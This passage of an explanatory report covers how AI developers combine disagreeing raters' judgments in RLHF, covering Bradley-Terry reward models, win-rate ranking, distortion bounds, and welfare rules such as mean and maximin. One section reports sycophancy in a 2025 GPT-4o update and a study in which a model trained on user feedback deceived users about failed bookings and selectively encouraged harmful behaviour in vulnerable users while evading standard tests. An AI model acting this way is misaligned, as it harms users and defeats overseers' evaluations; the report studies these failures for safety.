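# Average, worst-off or in between: how to combine raters' feedback when training AI assistants

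## How raters' judgments become an assistant's behaviour

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training may give unhelpful or unsafe replies, so developers train it further on people's judgments of its replies. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters (annotators or labelers in many papers) compare replies. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and the assistant learns to give replies that the second model scores highly.

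Raters agree about many replies. Nearly all of them will mark down a wrong date, for example, but they are less likely to agree on how blunt a piece of medical advice should be, or on whether a joke about religion is acceptable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when raters disagree in this way, training combines conflicting preferences into a collective decision as well as estimating what people like. Such decisions are the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and similar procedures. A welfare rule is a formula that turns the satisfaction of many people into one number to maximize. A developer might maximize average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the group that the assistant serves worst, or a sum that gives extra weight to the people it serves badly. A developer who never considers the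 matter still ends up with some rule, because training has to combine the judgments somehow.

Part of the conflict disappears if the assistant adapts to each user or presents several views of a contested question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on these and related approaches. If everyone gets the same default reply, somebody still has to decide how to combine the raters' judgments.

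### From comparisons to rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a three-stage process. Developers first train the language model to imitate good replies that people have written, which produces the reference policy. In this field, a policy is the assistant described by the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ it assigns to every possible reply $y$ for each prompt $x$. Imitation is limited because written examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct form. Most people find it much easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one.

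In the next stage, raters therefore compare replies to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on replies from many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second reply. Each choice becomes one record containing the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one.

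A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It assigns each reply a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and the usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

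Raters split evenly between two replies with equal rewards. If the rewards differ by 1, a rater has a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring reply, and if they differ by 3, the chance is 95%. The formula can also be used to infer rewards from votes. If three quarters of raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, and no other comparisons involve the pair, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

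Developers fit the reward model by minimising the sum of penalties, one for each comparison in the data. Each penalty equals $\log(1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)})$, where $r^+$ is the reward of the reply the rater chose and $r^-$ is that of the other. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so it can score replies that no rater has seen.

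Rewards of this kind have no natural zero. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding five points to every reply to a prompt would leave every predicted choice unchanged. A rater who picks one reply over another may like both or dislike both, and the recorded choice is the same.

### From rewards to behaviour

In the last stage, the developer trains the policy to earn high rewards without straying too far from the reference policy. The usual objective is

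$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is zero when the two are identical. In practice, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, developers apply the penalty by subtracting from each reply's reward $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. A reply that the new policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy did therefore loses about $2.3\beta$ points.

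The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes. If it overrates long replies, for example, a policy trained without the penalty will become long-winded, and its rewards will rise while real raters grow less satisfied. The penalty limits this effect by keeping the policy near its starting point.

$\beta$ also governs how strongly the policy responds to differences of opinion among raters. If nothing but the objective constrains training, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy gives two replies equally often, and three quarters of raters prefer one of them, so that its reward is 1.1 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained assistant gives the favoured reply three times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 9 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 59,000 to 1, so the assistant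 almost never gives the reply that a quarter of raters prefer. Halpern and colleagues, who use the symbol $\beta$ for the inverse quantity, warn that optimization can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

Developers often use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this last stage, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

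In 2026, developers use human feedback alongside AI feedback, in which a model judges replies against written principles. They also use written specifications of intended behaviour, which developers around the world have begun to publish, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 names the values in a written constitution as the aim of later training and still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of crowd workers. OpenAI's raters follow its Model Spec when they create preference data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). It is hard to tell from outside how much each method contributes. The Future of Life Institute called the effect of any one of Anthropic's techniques unclear, and OpenAI's *Inside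 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states only that different aspects of behaviour often need different techniques. Developers who use written principles still have to deal with disagreement, because writing a constitution means combining people's views about what belongs in it.

### Where the disagreement goes

This process turns many people's separate choices into one policy, and disagreement is reduced at several points along the way. The first comes before any training, when the developer recruits raters. They are a small sample, and the reward model has to generalize from them to everyone who will use the assistant. Wu and Bodhwani treat whose preferences define success as a separate choice from what the assistant should do about disagreement, and the arithmetic supports this distinction. The share of a pool that prefers a reply is the average of the shares within each group, weighted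 by group size. Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another prefer a certain reply. With those preferences fixed, the reply has 78% support in a pool with four raters from the first group for every one from the second, and 60% in an evenly divided pool.

In pooled training, the developer then puts all the comparisons into one dataset without recording who made them. Some developers also have several raters judge the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, so a 51 to 49 split is recorded the same way as a 99 to 1 split. Halpern and colleagues list several prominent systems built this way.

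The reward model loses more information, because it gives each reply a single number. Suppose again that three quarters of the choices favour one reply. Every rater might find the two replies close and pick that one three times out of four, or three quarters of the raters might firmly prefer it while the rest just as firmly prefer the other. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same difference of 1.1 points in both cases, because it treats all variation as noise around a shared opinion. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the usual result as a "majoritarian compromise". A model can also match the pooled data closely and still be wrong about each group. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, one of two equal-sized groups chooses an option 80% of the time and the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups'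 rates still predicts the overall figure of 50% perfectly.

Finally, the policy objective averages over prompts, weighting each by how often it appears in training. People whose questions are rare there therefore have little influence, however well the reward model scores the replies to them. The penalty weight $\beta$ determines how much probability the policy gives the highest-scoring reply. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that shares them. A developer who wants a different welfare rule can thus intervene at more than one stage, for instance by reweighting the raters, fitting a separate reward model for each group, or changing what the policy maximizes.

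### Badly served people and bad replies

A developer who wants to guard against bad outcomes has to specify which ones. Statisticians call the extreme end of a distribution its tail, and two tails matter for an assistant: the users it consistently serves badly, and the replies that turn out badly, whoever receives them. Replies vary even when the prompt does not, because a policy is a probability distribution, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) defines the value of a prompt as the average reward over the replies that the policy might give. This average does not show how bad the worst replies are.

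The same set of bad replies can leave one person much worse off than everyone else or affect everyone equally. Suppose ten people each ask an assistant ten questions, and they rate their satisfaction with ninety of the replies at 8 out of 10 and with the other ten at 1. If all ten bad replies go to the same person, that person's average is 1 and everyone else's is 8. If each person receives one bad reply, everyone's average is 7.3. The overall average is 7.3 in both cases, and the number of bad replies is the same, so a developer who inspects only the worst replies cannot tell an assistant that always fails one person from one that occasionally fails everyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers whose preferences count in its discussion of RLHF, and measures of risk in a separate chapter on robust reinforcement learning.

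### Three replies and a hundred users

We can compare welfare rules by applying them to the same small example. An assistant has 100 users, 80 in a majority group and 20 in a minority group, and all of them send it the same prompt. It can give reply A, B or C. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 10, the scale means the same thing for everyone, and members of the same group are equally satisfied with any given reply.

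| Reply | Satisfaction of each majority user (80) | Satisfaction of each minority user (20) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

The groups rank the replies in opposite orders. If the assistant gives B instead of A, each majority user loses 1 point and each minority user gains 2. If it gives C instead of B, each majority user loses another 3 points and each minority user gains only 1 more. The choice among the replies therefore depends on how the developer weighs one group's gains against the other's losses.

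Three rules are the main candidates. The mean rule selects the reply with the highest average satisfaction across the 100 users. Maximin selects the reply whose worst-served group is most satisfied. Priority weighting, which philosophers call prioritarianism, gives more weight to a gain the worse served its recipient is, then selects the reply with the highest weighted total.

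## What ordinary pooled training maximizes, and whom it fails

Pooled training gives every comparison the same weight, but it does not in general follow the mean rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by how often they win. A reply that most raters slightly prefer can therefore beat one that would make raters more satisfied on average.

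### Ranking by win rate

A reply's average win rate is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any score to any reply.

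The result follows from the way the Bradley-Terry model fits data. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each reply add up to the wins that the reply actually had:

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

Here $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of choices that favour $y$ over $y'$, and a reply counts as winning half the time against itself. The left side rises with $r(y)$, and every reply is compared with the same set of replies, so a reply that wins more often must have a higher reward.

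In the example with 100 users, suppose that everyone always picks the reply they like more. A then wins 80% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 20%, so training ranks A first. The result would be the same if minority users rated A at 0 instead of 2, because they already reject it in every comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Including the information slightly inconveniences them but greatly helps the students who need it, so it raises average satisfaction. But answers that include it lose most comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

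Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the win rate and the mean agree in populations where raters' departures from the average behave like the same kind of random noise for every reply. The Pell Grant case is different because income affects how much students value one particular piece of information.

### How hesitation reveals intensity

Real raters do not always pick their favourite, and their inconsistency carries information about how strongly they feel. Consider two replies, X and Y:

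| Reply | Satisfaction of 60% of raters | Satisfaction of 40% of raters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 6.6 |

If raters always pick their favourite, X wins 60% of comparisons and pooled training ranks it first, although Y has a much higher mean. If their choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, with one unit of reward per point of satisfaction, the larger group, which prefers X by only 1 point, picks it 73% of the time. The smaller group prefers Y by 8 points and almost never picks X. X then wins $0.6 \times 0.73 + 0.4 \times 0.0003$, or about 44%, of comparisons, so Y ranks first.

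This signal fades as preferences get stronger. A rater with a 4-point preference already picks the favourite 98% of the time, so doubling that preference to 8 points hardly changes the vote. If these raters were more decisive, with more than about 1.6 units of reward per point, X would win again.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how pooled training affects each rater's influence. It represents a rater's preferences as a list of weights on features of a reply. When the differences between replies follow a normal distribution, pooled training recovers an average of these lists in which less predictable raters count for more. Each list's influence is proportional to the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the rater's chance of picking a given reply. This is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and about 0.01 for someone who makes the same choice 99 times in 100.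 In one of the paper's examples, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 point and 30% oppose it by at least 3, and training favours the option however strongly the 30% object.

Pooled training can also favour a compromise that nobody much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest mean reward, at 1 compared with 1.33 for both long and short ones, but they win 50.3% of their comparisons and rank first. Shirali and colleagues also proved that DPO follows win rates, so skipping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

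### The choice of comparisons

A reply's win rate depends on which replies it is compared with, so the result of training depends on which comparisons the developer asks raters to make. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of rater disagree about two replies with mean rewards of 4.5 and 5. When a third reply makes up 2% of the replies raters see, the reply with the higher mean reward ranks first. Raising the third reply's share to 4% reverses the order of the original two, even with unlimited data.

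To see how often this might happen with real opinions, the researchers took 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They inferred the strength of people's preferences from their answers, then calculated win rates under different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix altered the ranking of the answers for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. An AI assistant's replies might change rank more or less often than these survey answers did.

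### How much average satisfaction training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far training can fall short of the best possible average satisfaction. They define distortion as the highest average that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average that training achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that training always achieves the best possible average, while a distortion of 5 means that it may achieve only a fifth of it.

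In the paper's model, satisfaction $u$ runs from 0 to 1, and a rater picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(s[u(y) - u(y')])$, where $s$ measures how decisive raters are. The paper writes $s$ as $\beta$, but this report uses $\beta$ for the weight of the KL penalty. Scoring satisfaction from 0 to 10, with each point worth one unit of reward, corresponds to $s = 10$.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

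$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 5 when $s = 10$. The proof imagines a small minority who love one reply and a large majority who slightly prefer all the others, with the group sizes chosen so that every vote is a tie. The minority's favourite has about five times the average satisfaction of any other reply, but nothing in the votes distinguishes it.

Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses win rates directly instead of turning them into rewards. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies, each scored by how often raters prefer its replies to the other's. The solution is a policy that no other permitted policy can beat more than half the time. Even the policy with the highest average satisfaction cannot do so, which limits how much lower the solution's average satisfaction can be. When $s$ is large,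 the bounds are roughly as follows.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can move freely | Distortion if it must stay near the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least $s$, at most $s^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $s$ |
| Nash learning | $s/2$ | $s/2$ |

The exponential result depends on an unusual combination of training data and reference policy. Suppose users rate three replies, P, Q and R, on the scale from 0 to 10. Nearly everyone rates P at 1, Q at 0 and R at 10, but one user in 5,000 rates Q at 10 and the others at 0. Suppose also that almost all the comparisons involving P or Q are against R. With $s = 10$, Q beats R about 25 times in 100,000, because of the few users who prefer it, while P beats R about 22 times. Q therefore gets a higher reward than P, although P's average satisfaction is about 500 times as high. This ranking does no harm if the assistant can give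 R. But if the reference policy almost never gives R and the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it, the assistant has to choose between P and Q, and it chooses Q.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a response presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They studied RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme rewards can be. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to $s \times B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's frequency in the training comparisons and its frequency under the reference policy. When the two frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to $s$, which is the best possible rate apart from a constant factor. According to the paper's conference summary, losses are relatively moderate unless the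 mismatch is extreme.

Both papers, which share an author in Nika Haghtalab, can be right because they describe different conditions. Gölz and colleagues had noted that their exponential bound relies on a mismatch, and they left the matched case open. A developer can come close to the favourable condition by having raters compare replies sampled from the reference policy. Comparisons between replies from many different models, like those in PRISM, may not meet it. Even the favourable result is a guarantee about the average, so a policy can satisfy it while serving a minority very badly.

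### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A better algorithm cannot always recover the mean from pooled data, because populations with different means can produce the same votes. In the noisy example above, X won 44% of comparisons and Y's mean was 2.6 points higher. In another possible population, 40% of raters prefer X by 8 points and 60% prefer Y by 2.7. X again wins 44% of comparisons, but X's mean is 1.6 points higher. If each rater answers once and nobody records who they are, the two datasets look the same however large they grow.

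Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility for raters who always choose their favourite. Shirali and colleagues extended it to noisy raters, showing that if there are at least two types of rater, no method can reliably learn the ranking by mean satisfaction without information about who answered.

A little information about raters is enough to distinguish the two populations above. If a random rater judges X against Y twice, with independent noise each time, they pick X both times in about 32% of cases in the first population and 40% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use such paired answers to estimate how much raters disagree, and then use that estimate to correct DPO. The correction brings DPO's results closer to the mean but does not guarantee that they match it.

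If every type of rater labels every comparison, DPO can recover the mean exactly, given enough data, but the method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that recovers the mean must discard the comparisons on which types disagree. They tested the approach by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on data from three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average ranking rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. A developer who can identify the types could instead train a reward model for each and average their scores, which uses all the data but costs more.

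The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs no information about raters. Ordinary training adjusts rewards to match the size of each majority, but the sign estimator counts only whether the reward model ranks each pair the same way as the rater did, which pushes the model toward the majority's choice on every pair. The method assumes that people's satisfaction is spread symmetrically around the average, in which case the majority's choice is also the reply with the higher average satisfaction.

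In tests with simulated people modelled on real users, the method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The simulations did not assume symmetry, which is encouraging. But symmetry fails when a few people have a great deal at stake and everyone else has little, as with the Pell Grants. In the example where 30% of users strongly oppose an option, at least 51% of the choices still favour that option, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as ordinary training.

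### Breaking unanimous and majority preferences

The Borda result assumes that a reward model can give any reply any reward. In practice, a reward model calculates rewards from features of the text, so changing the reward of one reply also changes the rewards of similar replies. As a result, the rewards can violate even Pareto optimality, the very weak requirement that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply should get the higher reward.

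Ge and colleagues (2024) showed that reward models that add up weighted features can violate this requirement. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that more flexible models can violate it too. For polynomial reward models of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, there is a dataset on which training reverses a unanimous preference.

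These failures can involve two nearly identical replies, one of which everyone finds slightly better. Most of the training loss comes from disputed comparisons between very different replies, and the rewards that best fit those comparisons can put the similar pair in the wrong order while adding almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that such datasets exist, but not that they are common. Their voters can also stand for written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They consider Pareto optimality more relevant to principles because large groups of people rarely agree unanimously. For the simplest reward models, they restored Pareto optimality in an idealized setting where comparisons evenly cover all the directions in which replies can differ.

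Even in that setting, training can fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward model to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some ranking can do so. Because training ranks replies by win rate, this can happen even with no limit on the reward model. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, but X wins 60% of its comparisons and Y wins 70%, so training ranks Y first. This need not be a fault if the goal is average satisfaction, since Y may well have the higher average.

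*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) enforces both requirements by letting each reply's reward depart slightly from the value its features imply. These adjustments exist only for replies in the training data, so the method also penalizes the underlying model for ranking pairs wrongly. On a dataset from real deliberations, the resulting model had 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same kind.

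### When approval rises and people are worse off

So far we have assumed that people prefer the replies that serve them better. But developers also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes approve of replies that harm them.

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy". OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

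The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the model did well in the company's automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. An earlier company statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

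In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) later explained how training can magnify a small bias. If the reward model gives higher scores on average to replies that endorse a user's false belief than to replies that correct it, light training makes endorsement more common. With stronger training, a few endorsing replies with very high rewards can have the same effect. For example, if the reference policy endorses a false belief half the time and every endorsing reply scores 0.2 points more than every correction, training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 raises the endorsement rate to 88%. In their experiments, they found that such reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting just enough reward from endorsing replies to keep endorsement from rising above its original level.

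A model can also learn to harm only a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they updated the model to produce more replies like those rated highly and fewer like those rated poorly. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour and politics. When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use or violence and to falsely tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

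The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognize the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still advising everyone else appropriately. Among 100 users, this would harm two people while average approval rose. Switching to maximin would not help if the developer measured satisfaction by the same ratings, because the two harmed users would appear well served.

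Several safeguards had limited success. The harmful behaviour persisted even when standard safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

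The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these experiments used simulated users. Williams and colleagues add that paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

Later evidence from real people suggests that the problem extends beyond a small, vulnerable group. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one and rated its replies more highly. They also became less willing to repair a conflict with another person, and the effect appeared across a broad population. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Anthropic's Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine people's ability to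 think and act for themselves received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. The researchers note that this may reflect a weakness of training on short-term preferences or a lasting human wish to defer to others.

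## Deciding whose satisfaction counts and on what scale

A welfare rule combines satisfaction scores, so a developer must first decide whose scores to combine and how to make them comparable. Either decision can change which reply the rule selects. In the example with 100 users, if every user counts equally, reply A has the highest average at 7.6, compared with 7.2 for B and 5 for C. If the two groups count equally, B comes first with 6, ahead of A with 5.5. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give equal weight to each "party", which may be one person or a whole group, and describe this as a normative choice.

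### Individuals, declared groups and clusters

Counting individuals comes closest to the idea that nobody should be badly served, but it needs the most data. Each rater has to give many answers and consent to the developer linking them. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduce the data needed by learning features that all raters share and then estimating how each person weighs them. But they proved that in the worst case, the error for one person shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers that person gives, so halving the error takes four times as many answers, all from that person.

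Maximin is especially sensitive to such errors, because the lowest of many uncertain estimates is often low by chance. Suppose 100 people each have a true satisfaction of 7 and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The lowest estimate will typically be about 4.5, so maximin will favour someone who is no worse off than anyone else.

Averaging over a group reduces the noise but can hide members who are badly served. Suppose the majority's score of 9 for reply A came from 72 people with scores of 10 and eight with scores of 0. Those eight would be worse off than anyone in the minority, but a rule that compares group averages would count them among the best served.

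If the developer defines the groups in advance, for example by age or political views, raters must agree to disclose personal traits. The developer will also miss people who share a problem but none of the listed traits. Traits overlap too, and ten yes-or-no traits produce up to 1,024 combinations, many with very few raters. The algorithm in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids splitting the data this way. It uses one comparison per user and aims to serve each overlapping group nearly as well as the best single policy for that group would. The amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but doubles when the smallest group's share of users halves. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group would have been 1.08 times as satisfied under its own best policy as it was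 under the algorithm's, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning.

The algorithm can give different groups different replies, so it needs data on users' traits both during training and when they use the assistant. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, a study of public policy, explain that decision makers often cannot use such information because the law may forbid it, people may consider it unfair, and some traits are costly to collect or easy to misreport. A developer who cannot use traits when the assistant replies can still use those recorded in the training data to check how a single policy serves each group.

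A developer who knows nothing about raters' traits can look for clusters of people who answer alike. One method is expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning raters to clusters and fitting a reward model to each cluster. The developer still needs several answers known to come from the same rater. Park and colleagues show that with too few clusters, people with different preferences share a reward model, and with too many, each model has little data. Their method chooses clusters that fit raters well on average, so it may split a large group in two before it separates a small group with very different preferences.

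Developers may remove some raters before grouping the rest. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove people who give too many unexpected answers as one of developers' design questions. Such a filter catches careless raters, but it can also remove a minority if the majority's answers determine what counts as expected.

### How raters and rating methods change the model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how such decisions affect trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies to gender-related prompts and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated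 the same reply disagreed in 85% of cases.

Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers used DPO to train seven open models on equal amounts of data from different groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

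The rating scale and the treatment of disagreement had larger effects on toxicity:

| Rating scale | Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | All | 0.242 |
| Three points | All | 0.225 |
| Two points | All except neutral ones | 0.198 |
| Five points | Average for each reply | 0.229 |
| Five points | Majority's rating for each reply | 0.158 |
| Five points | One rater's rating for each reply | 0.146 |
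| Five points | Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating gives a model more examples to learn from, which may explain part of this method's advantage over majority voting. But averaging leaves only one rating per reply and did almost as well, so the information that majority voting discards seems to matter too. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, but the study did not measure how satisfied each group was with the trained models, and lower toxicity does not necessarily mean higher satisfaction.

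Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A model trained on "women's ratings" is therefore trained on quite different opinions.

### Why ratings and comparisons do not show who is worst off

Gaps between groups' ratings are hard to interpret. Men may be less troubled by the same replies, or they may use the scale differently. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, notes that on a scale from 0 to 100, some raters use a narrow range, some use a wide one, and some start from a different baseline. A developer could subtract each rater's average score to correct for different baselines. But this would also hide real disadvantage, because someone who gives low scores after consistently bad service would look the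 same as a harsh grader.

Comparisons avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently, but the rewards fitted to them have no natural zero, and the size of reward differences is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a consistency parameter, which is larger for people whose choices follow their preferences more closely. In these models, the probability of a choice depends only on the product of consistency and preference strength. A rater who picks a reply 82% of the time might prefer it by 1.5 points and have ordinary consistency, or prefer it by 3 points and be half as consistent.

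"Worst off" therefore has no definite meaning until the developer sets a zero and a unit for each group. Changing the minority's zero or unit is enough to make maximin select any of the three replies:

| Scores (majority, minority) | A | B | C | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 2 | 8, 4 | 5, 5 | C |
| Minority's scores doubled | 9, 4 | 8, 8 | 5, 10 | B |
| Minority's scores raised by 10 | 9, 12 | 8, 14 | 5, 15 | A |

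Raising all of the minority's scores by the same amount doesn't change how its raters compare responses. Doubling the scores doesn't change the comparisons either if those raters are half as consistent as the developer assumed.

The mean rule requires less information. Raising the minority's scores by 10 adds 2 points to every reply's average and leaves the order unchanged. The unit still matters, because doubling the minority's scores gives A and B the same average, 8.

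### Mistaking indecision for disadvantage

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, a paper on maximin training, present a lemma that seems to offer a way around this problem. For each group $u$, they consider the policy that ordinary training would produce from that group's rewards alone:

$$\nu_u(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_u(x)}$$

Here $Z_u(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The entropy of this policy measures how widely it spreads its probability, and is zero if one reply has all the probability and highest if every reply is equally likely. According to the lemma, the group with the lowest reward under maximin training is the one whose policy $\nu_u$ has the highest entropy. If this were true, comparisons alone would be enough to identify the worst-served group, because adding a constant to a group's rewards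 leaves $\nu_u$ unchanged.

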